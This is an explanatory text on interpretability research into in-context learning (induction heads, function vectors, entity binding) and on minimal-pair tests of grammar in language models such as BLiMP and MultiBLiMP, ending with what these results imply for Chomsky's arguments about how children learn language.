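Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 models, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed at the same time. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the improvement.

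The strongest evidence came from removing heads. In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. For the largest models, the only evidence was that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. The paper acknowledged that both changes could have a common cause. For example, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible.

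*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes induction heads in eight small open models. Removing the strongest one reduced in-context copying, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer reduced it about as much or more. Attention finds the earlier token, but copying also depends on the feed-forward network.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding repeated strings of random tokens to the training text. The heads became more active, but few-shot results did not reliably improve in models of up to 1 billion weights. Removing the top 2% of induction heads did the most harm to models trained only on natural text. A high score on the random-token test therefore shows that a head can copy, but not how much the model depends on it.

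### From copying tokens to copying meanings

Some heads that pass the random-token test also match text less literally. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that, during translation, attended to the next word to be translated in the original sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type, compared with the roughly 25% expected if attention were spread evenly over the four equally common types.

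Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have partly separate heads for copying tokens and for copying meanings. Their example is "waxwing", which a tokenizer may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They looked for heads whose output just before "w" raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. A head that copies one token at a time should have no such effect, so these heads probably carry the whole word. These heads, which they call concept induction heads, also tend to attend to the last token of a word, where earlier research had found most of the information about the word's meaning.

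They then removed each kind of head from four models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Without its strongest token induction heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated word for word. For example, it changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Without its concept induction heads, it could still copy nonsense but was much worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token induction heads from Pythia, the oldest model, were less clear.

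The concept heads' output does not seem specific to one language. Feucht and colleagues took this output from a prompt translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Literal copying may develop first. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual model from scratch, and it copied words well before it could translate them.

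### Function vectors

Concept heads carry a word's meaning, but the model also needs to know whether to translate the word, give its opposite or do something else with it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry information about the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a function vector. They obtained one for antonyms as follows:

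1. They gave the model many prompts with pairs of opposites and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might appear with "short", which made the correct answer less probable.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered.
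4. They repeated this for every head and for many other tasks, selected the heads with the largest average effect, and added up those heads' average outputs for antonyms.

For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the researchers built the vector from 10 of the model's 448 heads. They then gave the model a single word with no examples or instructions and added the vector about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only items that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores.

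The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued sentences that began "When I think of x, I usually", where x was a word. Its continuations contained the opposite of x 61% of the time with the vector added and never without it.

A function vector specifies the task but does not contain the answers. If adding a vector v to the representation of "hot" were enough by itself to produce "cold", v would equal cold − hot, and adding it to "cold" would give 2 × cold − hot, which is not "hot". The remaining layers therefore have to find the opposite. Consistent with this, function vectors had much less effect when Todd and colleagues added them in a late layer.

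This suggests that, for these tasks at least, the examples mostly select something the model already learned in training. Capital cities and French translations have to come from its weights. But the numbering in the lines of months, colours and numbers was arbitrary, so the model could get it only from the prompt. The answer to the question Brown and colleagues left open may therefore depend on the task, and many real prompts probably involve both earlier learning and new information. A prompt for sorting customer complaints uses the model's knowledge of complaints, but the categories may be the company's own, which the model would have to get from the prompt.

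Work on function vectors also changed the assessment of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Heads that score high on the test for one kind tend to score fairly high on the test for the other, so removing induction heads can also remove heads that carry function vectors. When the researchers kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion weights reduced few-shot accuracy only slightly more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, even when the strongest induction heads remained.

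The two studies also measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the loss at early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Induction heads help a model predict the later parts of a text, which often repeat names and phrases, but this is a different skill from working out a task from ten examples.

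Induction heads may still help models acquire the ability. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector heads, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

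How much a model relies on induction heads and on function-vector heads also depends on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with models that gain layers during training or use the same layers repeatedly. In all of them, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the models with added or repeated layers relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformers did.

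### Keeping track of who has what

A prompt often mentions several people or things, and the model has to connect each with the right details. Suppose a user writes that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model needs general knowledge to identify Bangkok as Thailand's capital, but it can connect Bob with Thailand only by using the prompt.

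Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a kind of label, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of names and details that belong together:

vector at "Bob" = representation of Bob + name label 2

vector at "Thailand" = representation of Thailand + country label 2

Alice and France get label 1. The label depends only on whether a pair comes first or second in the text. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label has the same number as Bob's.

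If this is right, swapping the labels should change the answers in a predictable way. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between labels 1 and 2 by averaging over many prompts, then added it to one vector and subtracted it from the other in a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights. The last column of the table gives the accuracy for the second person, judged against the prompt.

| Change | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Predicted answer for Bob | Accuracy |
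|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Bangkok | 100% |
| Countries' labels exchanged | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Paris | 3% |
| People's labels exchanged | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Paris | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Bangkok | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Labels from one task often worked in another. In prompts with three people, labels taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 33% by chance. However, Feng and Steinhardt describe one question-answering task for which the model uses a different mechanism.

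These experiments used only two or three pairs. Later researchers concluded that models find the right pair by its place in the order, such as "the second pair". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this stops working well in longer lists. They gave the model a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the model's internal state at the end of the question with one from another prompt, which asked what Ann loves. In that prompt Ann was second in the list and loved pie. The new answer depends on what the transplanted state contains:

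| Content of the transplanted state | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place in the order ("the second pair") | jam |
| The name in the question ("whatever goes with Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word ("pie") | pie |

The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups of items, the order determined most answers for groups near the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% for those in the middle, where the models relied more on the name or the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. For one of the smaller models, a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using only the order scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

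Models need the pointer because the causal mask lets information pass only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the vector at "tea", so a model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for the word whose vector carries Tim's name. It can't answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, because nothing about tea can reach the vector at "Tim". Instead, it has to get a pointer to "Tim" from elsewhere and follow it back.

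Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the items. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, information about the order almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the name also became less useful. They suggest this may be one reason models tend to miss information in the middle of long prompts.

### What is still unexplained in large models

The largest model in these internal experiments had 72 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes induction in larger models as more complex but the same in principle. Many recent models rely mostly on linear layers. Such a layer might continue a repeated sequence without a head that passes the usual test, because the test measures attention to a particular earlier token.

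The tasks are a greater limitation. Most have answers of one or a few words, and the models could often already do them. The experiments explain fairly well how a model repeats an unfamiliar surname, infers that a prompt wants antonyms, or tracks which of two people lives in Thailand. They explain much less about how a model writes a long program in an invented programming language from a description of it. The model has to get the rules from the prompt and combine them in ways that none of the examples show, and no known set of heads accounts for this.

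## Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Linguists study grammar largely by asking people which sentences sound acceptable. A base model may not answer such a question sensibly, but it gives every sentence a probability, and most tests of a model's grammar rely on that. The tester takes two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one acceptable and the other not, and checks which of them the model finds more probable. The two sentences form a minimal pair. A typical test goes as follows:

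1. Choose a construction, such as agreement between subject and verb.
2. Write or generate many minimal pairs for it, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim".
3. Run the model on both sentences and compare their probabilities.
4. Add control pairs that rule out other reasons for the preference, such as one word being more common than the other.
5. Count the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence is more probable. Guessing gives 50%.

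Some researchers also record the margin, ln P(acceptable) − ln P(unacceptable), which measures how strongly the model prefers one sentence.

### Why the sentences have to match

A sentence's probability depends partly on how common its words are, so a model's grammar can't be tested by simply checking whether grammatical sentences in general are more probable than ungrammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) give an example in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that being grammatical is different from being probable.

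Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why matched pairs avoid the problem. They assume that a writer starts with a message m, which has some probability P(m), and usually puts it into words correctly. With a small probability ε the writer makes an error, and there are K possible errors. If the faulty sentence could only have come from that message, their assumptions give roughly:

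P(correct sentence) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(same sentence with one error) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m) × ε / K

If a correct sentence and a faulty one express the same message, dividing the first sentence's probability by the second's cancels out the probability of the message and gives K/ε, where K is the number of possible errors and ε is the proportion of sentences in which writers make an error. If writers made an error in one sentence out of 100 and there were 10 possible errors, the correct sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as the faulty one. But if the faulty sentence had a different message that was a million times as common, the faulty sentence would be 1,000 times as probable as the correct one.

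GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A pair such as "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" would also be a bad test of grammar, because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

Some critics object to the whole method because people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. Leivada and colleagues argue that if probability reflected grammar, a cutoff should separate good sentences from bad. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts that even a model that has learned the grammar may have no such cutoff. They tested this and two other predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the results agreed with all three.

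A model can score much higher on minimal pairs than on unmatched sentences. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion weights, on Dutch sentences. The model gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability in 86% of minimal pairs, but in only 63% of comparisons between randomly chosen acceptable and unacceptable sentences. A simple classifier that read the model's internal vectors raised the second figure to 73%, even though it was trained only on English. The model therefore has some information about grammaticality that sentence probabilities don't reflect. A high score on minimal pairs doesn't mean that someone could find the mistakes in an essay by looking for improbable sentences.

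### The keys to the cabinet

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". The usual test compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the same beginning. A model that simply preferred "are" everywhere would get every plural subject right and every singular subject wrong, so the full test has four conditions. Here they are with invented probabilities:

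| Beginning | "is" | "are" |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two sentences in each row differ only in the verb. The model gives the correct verb the higher probability after "keys" but not after "key". The two sentences in each column have the same verb, so how common the verb is doesn't affect the comparison. The model gets both columns right, because "is" is more probable after "key" than after "keys", and "are" is more probable after "keys" than after "key". The subject shifts the model's predictions in the right direction, but not always enough to overcome a general preference for "are".

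Futrell and Mahowald report results for GPT-2 that look much like this:

| Comparison | GPT-2 correct |
|---|---|
| Plural subject: "are" more probable than "is" | 100% |
| Singular subject: "is" more probable than "are" | 79% |
| "is" more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one | 100% |
| "are" more probable after a plural subject than after a singular one | 95% |

In an earlier experiment by Marvin and Linzen, people chose the right verb in 85% of such sentences. That figure is not split by singular and plural subjects, so it should be compared with GPT-2's average over both, which is about 90% if there were equally many of each. GPT-2 was roughly as accurate as people on this construction in 2019.

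Counting short word sequences can't explain the result. "Keys to the cabinet are" is five words long, so a program that only counts sequences of up to four words can't link "keys" to "are" here. Testers can rule out counting longer sequences as an explanation by adding more words between the subject and the verb.

### BLiMP

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to much of English grammar. It has 67 groups of 1,000 pairs, sorted into 12 categories. A program generates the sentences by filling linguists' templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Some of the sentences are strange, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally strange.

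The table shows half of the categories. The 5-gram model predicts words from counts of sequences of up to five words, and the last column shows the accuracy of individual crowd workers.

| Category | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 70.0% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
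| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
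| All 12 categories | | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" that normally appear only with a negation, a question or something similar. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of.

The human score of 88.6% includes mistakes by individual crowd workers, who earned 25 cents for five judgements. When Warstadt and colleagues took the majority vote of about 20 workers on each pair, it matched the labels 96.4% of the time. A model that scores 92% therefore does better than a typical worker but worse than the majority vote.

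A category score can also hide a model's failure to learn a rule. "Brett knew what many waiters find" is acceptable because "what" serves as the object of "find". The models Warstadt and colleagues tested were fairly good at rejecting sentences with "what" and a second object, but they failed to reject "Brett knew that many waiters find", in which "find" has no object. A model that had learned the general rule should reject both kinds of sentence.

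### MultiBLiMP

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a test set of 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. It covers only agreement in number, person and gender. Their program takes sentences whose grammar linguists have annotated, finds the subject and the verb, and changes the verb to a form that does not agree with the subject.

The program must first check that the language requires agreement. In the annotated Dutch sentences, 98.9% of verbs that follow a plural subject are plural. In Turkish, only 16.1% are, because the plural ending is optional. Counting the singular verb as a mistake would penalise a model for correct Turkish, so the program discards such cases.

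Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The two best, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. Gemma scored 98.0% on the 10% of languages most common on the web but 78.3% on the least common 60%. In 14 languages, a small model with only 125 million weights, trained on that language alone, was significantly better than every other model. Llama was best in two languages and Gemma in three. For a less common language, a small model trained only on that language may therefore be a better choice than a large general one.

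Tokenization also matters. Models made more mistakes when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the wrong one.

Post-training lowered scores by about 3.3 percentage points on average. It may damage a model's grammar in some languages, but it also teaches the model to write like an assistant, which changes the probabilities that the test measures. For that reason, Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested only base models.

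### What 337 articles found

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews research on syntax in transformers up to July 2025. It covers 337 of an initial 636 articles and records 3,074 results, with the construction, language, model and method for each. Earlier reviews mostly summarised the literature in words.

Twenty-five of the articles reported BLiMP scores, which averaged 72%. This is lower than GPT-2's score in 2019, since the average includes many small models, so it is not an estimate of what current models can do. The results for separate categories are more useful:

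| Type of construction | Median BLiMP score |
|---|---|
| All types of agreement | above 85% |
| Reflexives and their antecedents, verbs and their objects, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers, islands | below 75% |

The best model matched or beat individual people in 7 of the 11 categories the review compared. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, with quantifiers as the main exception. This pattern suggests a fairly general ability.

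Graichen and colleagues attribute the gap to meaning. Agreement depends mostly on the form of words, whereas whether "ever" is acceptable depends on what the rest of the sentence means. Ellipsis, or leaving out words that the reader can supply, is an exception. It also depends on meaning, yet several models did as well as people or better. However, BLiMP tests only a few special cases of ellipsis, and these may be easy.

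The review also analysed more than 1,500 accuracy scores outside the benchmarks, from 76 studies of 113 languages. Accuracy on agreement was about 11 percentage points higher than on the average construction, while accuracy on negation and on the choice of objects for a verb was about 9 points lower in each case. But accuracy was also below average on hierarchical structure, which is a matter of form, and 77% of the agreement results came from MultiBLiMP. The gap between form and meaning is therefore less clear in this larger and more varied set of results.

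A language's digital support, meaning how much data and software exists for it, had a large effect. Each step up a five-level scale was associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, or about 26 points from the lowest level to the highest.

These conclusions come mostly from studies of English and of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in hidden words, and its variants. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% included it. BERT accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together for 58%. Almost none of the results are direct evidence about the models people use now. Most studies only observed the models, and just 19% used interventions, such as altering a model's internal representation of grammatical number to see whether the verb changes. Graichen and colleagues add that journals and conferences tend to publish positive findings, though they doubt that this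 explains results from so many studies.

### Pairs that word counts can solve

The 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, scored 79.5% on BLiMP's irregular verb forms, such as "broke" and "broken", and 71.9% on verbs and their objects. A neural model could also get many of these pairs right by relying on short word sequences. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that BLiMP's templates produce sentences with little variety in structure, which makes this problem worse.

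Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, measured the effect. They made 12,866 pairs with negative polarity items in 33 languages, mostly by altering real sentences. For example, removing the negation from "She does not drink milk anymore" gives "She drinks milk anymore". They then separated the pairs that a 5-gram model got right from those it got wrong:

| Model | Pairs the 5-gram model solves | Other pairs | Difference |
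|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 points |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 points |

Güven and colleagues found that the 5-gram model's success or failure on a pair predicted the models' errors better than the other factors they examined, such as the distance between the negation and the word that needs it. Counts of short word sequences therefore inflate the scores of small models considerably, but they explain little of the largest model's success. Running a 5-gram model on the same test takes little compute, and a score reported without that comparison is hard to interpret.

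### Asking the model for its judgement

A tester can also ask the model directly whether a sentence such as "Every child have studied" is good English. This seems closer to how linguists work with people, but it tests more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". Such a model could know the structure of English perfectly and still be unable to answer.

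Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring probabilities with asking questions on six models. Measuring probabilities generally gave results at least as good as asking. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less its answers matched the measured probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not prove that the model lacks the rule. Asking is especially likely to hide the abilities of smaller models, according to *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024).

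This advice may now be out of date for large models. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which asking the model gave better results than using probabilities once models were large enough. Researchers often have to ask anyway, because companies with closed models may not let outsiders see the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew access to them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

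### Current models and saturated tests

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested three recent closed models on choosing the better sentence in each of 348 BLiMP pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs. The majority vote of five people agreed with the remaining judges on 93.4%. On pairs in Quebec French, the models scored 90.3% to 91.4%, slightly below the 92.9% for five people.

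At this level, the labels become a problem. In 19 of the 348 pairs, or 5.5%, no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. For example, they split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", although BLiMP accepts only the first. On such disputed pairs, the three models departed from BLiMP's answer in only 9% to 20% of cases, compared with 47% for a single human judge. The models may classify these sentences as the linguists do, or their training data may have included BLiMP, which has been public since 2019. Either way, a score near 100% on this test would not mean perfect agreement with English speakers.

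Using a model to remove the bad pairs makes the test easier. When Gemini rated the English and French sentences, it flagged many pairs that people considered fine. Ten smaller open models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on those Gemini accepted. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their average by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the higher scores overstated how well all of them had mastered the grammar.

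Models also score close to the maximum on some newer tests. All 12 multilingual models in BLiMPPI scored above 98% in English, while the 5-gram model scored 62.3%. Körner and colleagues call MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" because models with 125 million weights average 95.8% across European languages. A one-point difference between two large models on English agreement is very weak evidence about their grammar.

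BLiMPPI is also relevant to the gap between form and meaning, because negative polarity items were among the constructions that older models did poorly on. Güven and colleagues compared six models on BLiMPPI and MultiBLiMP in the 28 languages that both cover. On average, the models scored 4.7 points lower on polarity items than on agreement. The difference was 11.3 points for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2, but it had disappeared for the largest Gemma 3. For this construction at least, the gap seems to close once a model has learned a language well enough. It remains wide in languages with less data, and the 12 models averaged only 77.7% in Icelandic.

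Harder tests therefore have to use less common languages or rarer constructions. On some Japanese pairs with long-range dependencies, models tested in 2023 scored as low as 17%, so far below chance that some cue must have led them to the wrong sentence. For English, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) recommends going beyond BLiMP with a newer set, PoSH-Bench. It includes the contraction "wanna", which most speakers accept in "Who do you wanna meet?" but not in "Who do you wanna leave first?" when "who" refers to the person leaving.

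Researchers can also ask a model to analyse a sentence explicitly. In *Large linguistic models* (2023, since updated with newer models), Beguš and colleagues asked models to draw the syntactic tree of a sentence and to work out rules for the sounds of a language. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that writes out its reasoning before answering, did far better than the others, and Beguš and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning made the difference. Explicit analysis is a different skill from the one that minimal pairs test. Most English speakers would correct "the keys to the cabinet is" but could not draw its tree, and a model can learn to draw trees from linguistics textbooks.

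## What the grammar results imply about learning a language

GPT-2 usually picks the correct plural verb after "the keys to the cabinet", although nobody programmed a grammar into it. Many linguists had argued that a system that learns only from text could not do this. The two best-known arguments come from Noam Chomsky, one about statistics and the other about how children learn. Language models are much stronger evidence against the argument about statistics.

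### Colorless green ideas

In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both strings are nonsense, but English speakers accept only the first as grammatical. Chomsky assumed that no part of either string had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would then rule out both on the same grounds and could not explain why speakers treat them differently. He concluded that linguists should describe grammar with formal rules instead of statistics.

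The argument works against a program that only counts the word sequences it has seen, because both strings have a count of zero. But a neural network can give different probabilities to two sentences it has never seen. GPT-2 chose correctly in most of BLiMP's pairs, although its training text probably contained few sentences like the one about Sam and the glaciers. Chomsky's claim was therefore too broad. The original pair is no longer a good test, because textbooks quote the grammatical string so often.

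Similar predictions persisted for decades. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2015 review in which Chomsky and his co-authors argued that statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without certain formal structures built in.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's other argument starts from the fact that the sentences a child hears always fit more than one grammar. Suppose a child has heard only short sentences such as "The key is here" and "The keys are here". These fit a rule that the verb agrees with its subject, but they also fit a rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The two rules give different results only in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here". Children learn to use the subject, and Chomsky argued that they can do so from limited evidence because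 they are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the grammars they can consider.

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer one rule to another that fits the data equally well. Every learner needs one, including a neural network. Researchers disagree about whether children's bias is specific to language and strict enough to exclude some grammars.

A model trained on trillions of words can show whether a learner needs strict limits on the rules it can consider, though not what a child could learn from far fewer words. Learning theorists used to think these limits were necessary, because a learner without them might simply memorise its data. But networks large enough to memorise all their training data often handle new data better than smaller ones do, apparently because training steers them towards simple solutions. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that strict limits are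 not logically necessary for learning a language. Children may still have them, but showing this would require evidence about children.

### Controlling the training text

The strongest experiments remove the relevant sentences from the training text. Futrell and Mahowald describe a study in which Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models on English-like text where every subject stood right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Both of the child's possible rules, agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun, fit such text perfectly. The models still preferred "is" in the longer sentence, so they had generalised according to the subject rule. One possible reason is that "the key to the cabinets" appeared in the same places as "the key" elsewhere in the text, which is indirect evidence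 that the whole phrase works as a unit.

The training task also matters. In an earlier experiment, recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

Rare constructions raise a similar problem, because a learner may hardly ever encounter them. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days" by controlling their models' training data, and found that models can learn them from more common, related constructions.

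Models do not always generalise as people do. In *LLMs are not children*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Lidz and Howitt (2026) raise a specific objection. English speakers reject both "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need", and syntacticians attribute both judgements to the same restriction. When Howitt and colleagues gave a model extra training on acceptable sentences of the "It was syntax that" type, it learned the restriction for that type but lost it for the "easy" type. The model had apparently treated evidence about one construction as evidence against the other.

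### Learning what not to say

Children also learn that some sentences are wrong, although hardly anyone tells them so. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but not "She donated the library the books", even though "She gave the library the books" is fine. One explanation, statistical preemption, is that learners keep hearing one form where the other would have worked equally well, and infer that the other is not used. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that hearing a verb often in any form makes people reluctant to use it in new ways.

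Guo, Wu and Yiu (*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, 2026) tested both explanations on 14 base models. They measured how much less probable the unusual form was than the usual one, in bits per word, where each bit halves the probability. For verbs like "donate", the gap in Llama 2 (7 billion weights) averaged 2.41 bits, a factor of about 5 per word. For verbs like "give", it averaged 0.33 bits. Across 80 verbs, the model's gaps correlated at 0.79 with human preferences.

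To separate the explanations, Guo and colleagues compared 20 verbs that have one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. The gap was 2.36 bits for verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others, which favours preemption. They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences in which they had changed how often each form appeared:

| Fine-tuning sentences | Change in the gap, bits per word |
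|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Balanced sentences with other verbs | +0.03 |

The model therefore adjusts its preferences in response to competition between forms. Guo and colleagues interpret the usual form's larger effect as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that it may just reinforce an imbalance from pretraining. Fine-tuning a trained model also differs from how a child first learns these verbs.

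### How much text a learner needs

The amount of training data is the main remaining obstacle to drawing conclusions about children. Large models train on far more words than a person ever hears or reads, so researchers created BabyLM, a competition to train models on only as much text as a child might encounter. According to Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *LLMs as a platform for studying constraint interaction*, these models still fall short of people, so current designs do not seem able to learn everything they should from so little text.

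Children also often regularize forms that the adults around them use inconsistently, while language models often don't. Adding grammatical structure to a network makes it learn somewhat faster, but Futrell and Mahowald report that this has not come close to closing the gap between models and children. Something else could explain the gap, such as the sights and social situations that accompany the speech children hear.

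In some languages, even vast amounts of text have not been enough for models to learn the grammar reliably. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026), in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English*, describe a test of a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model of 2024 was 57% accurate, and almost all the others did worse than chance. The researchers estimate that children master the pattern from at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic corpus online has about 2.6 billion. Newer models may do better, but that would not mean they learn from as little language as a child does.

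### Impossible languages

If universal grammar restricts what people can learn, there should be languages that no child could acquire. Linguists' usual examples have rules based on counting, such as placing a negation after the third word of every sentence. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the models would be poor evidence about human learning, because they would lack the restriction that needs explaining.

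Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words by a fixed rule, and another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens after the verb. The models learned real English faster than any altered version. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this partly to a bias towards information locality, meaning that the models more easily learn languages in which words that help predict each other are close together, as "brown" and "box" are in "big brown box". Many of the altered versions separate such words.

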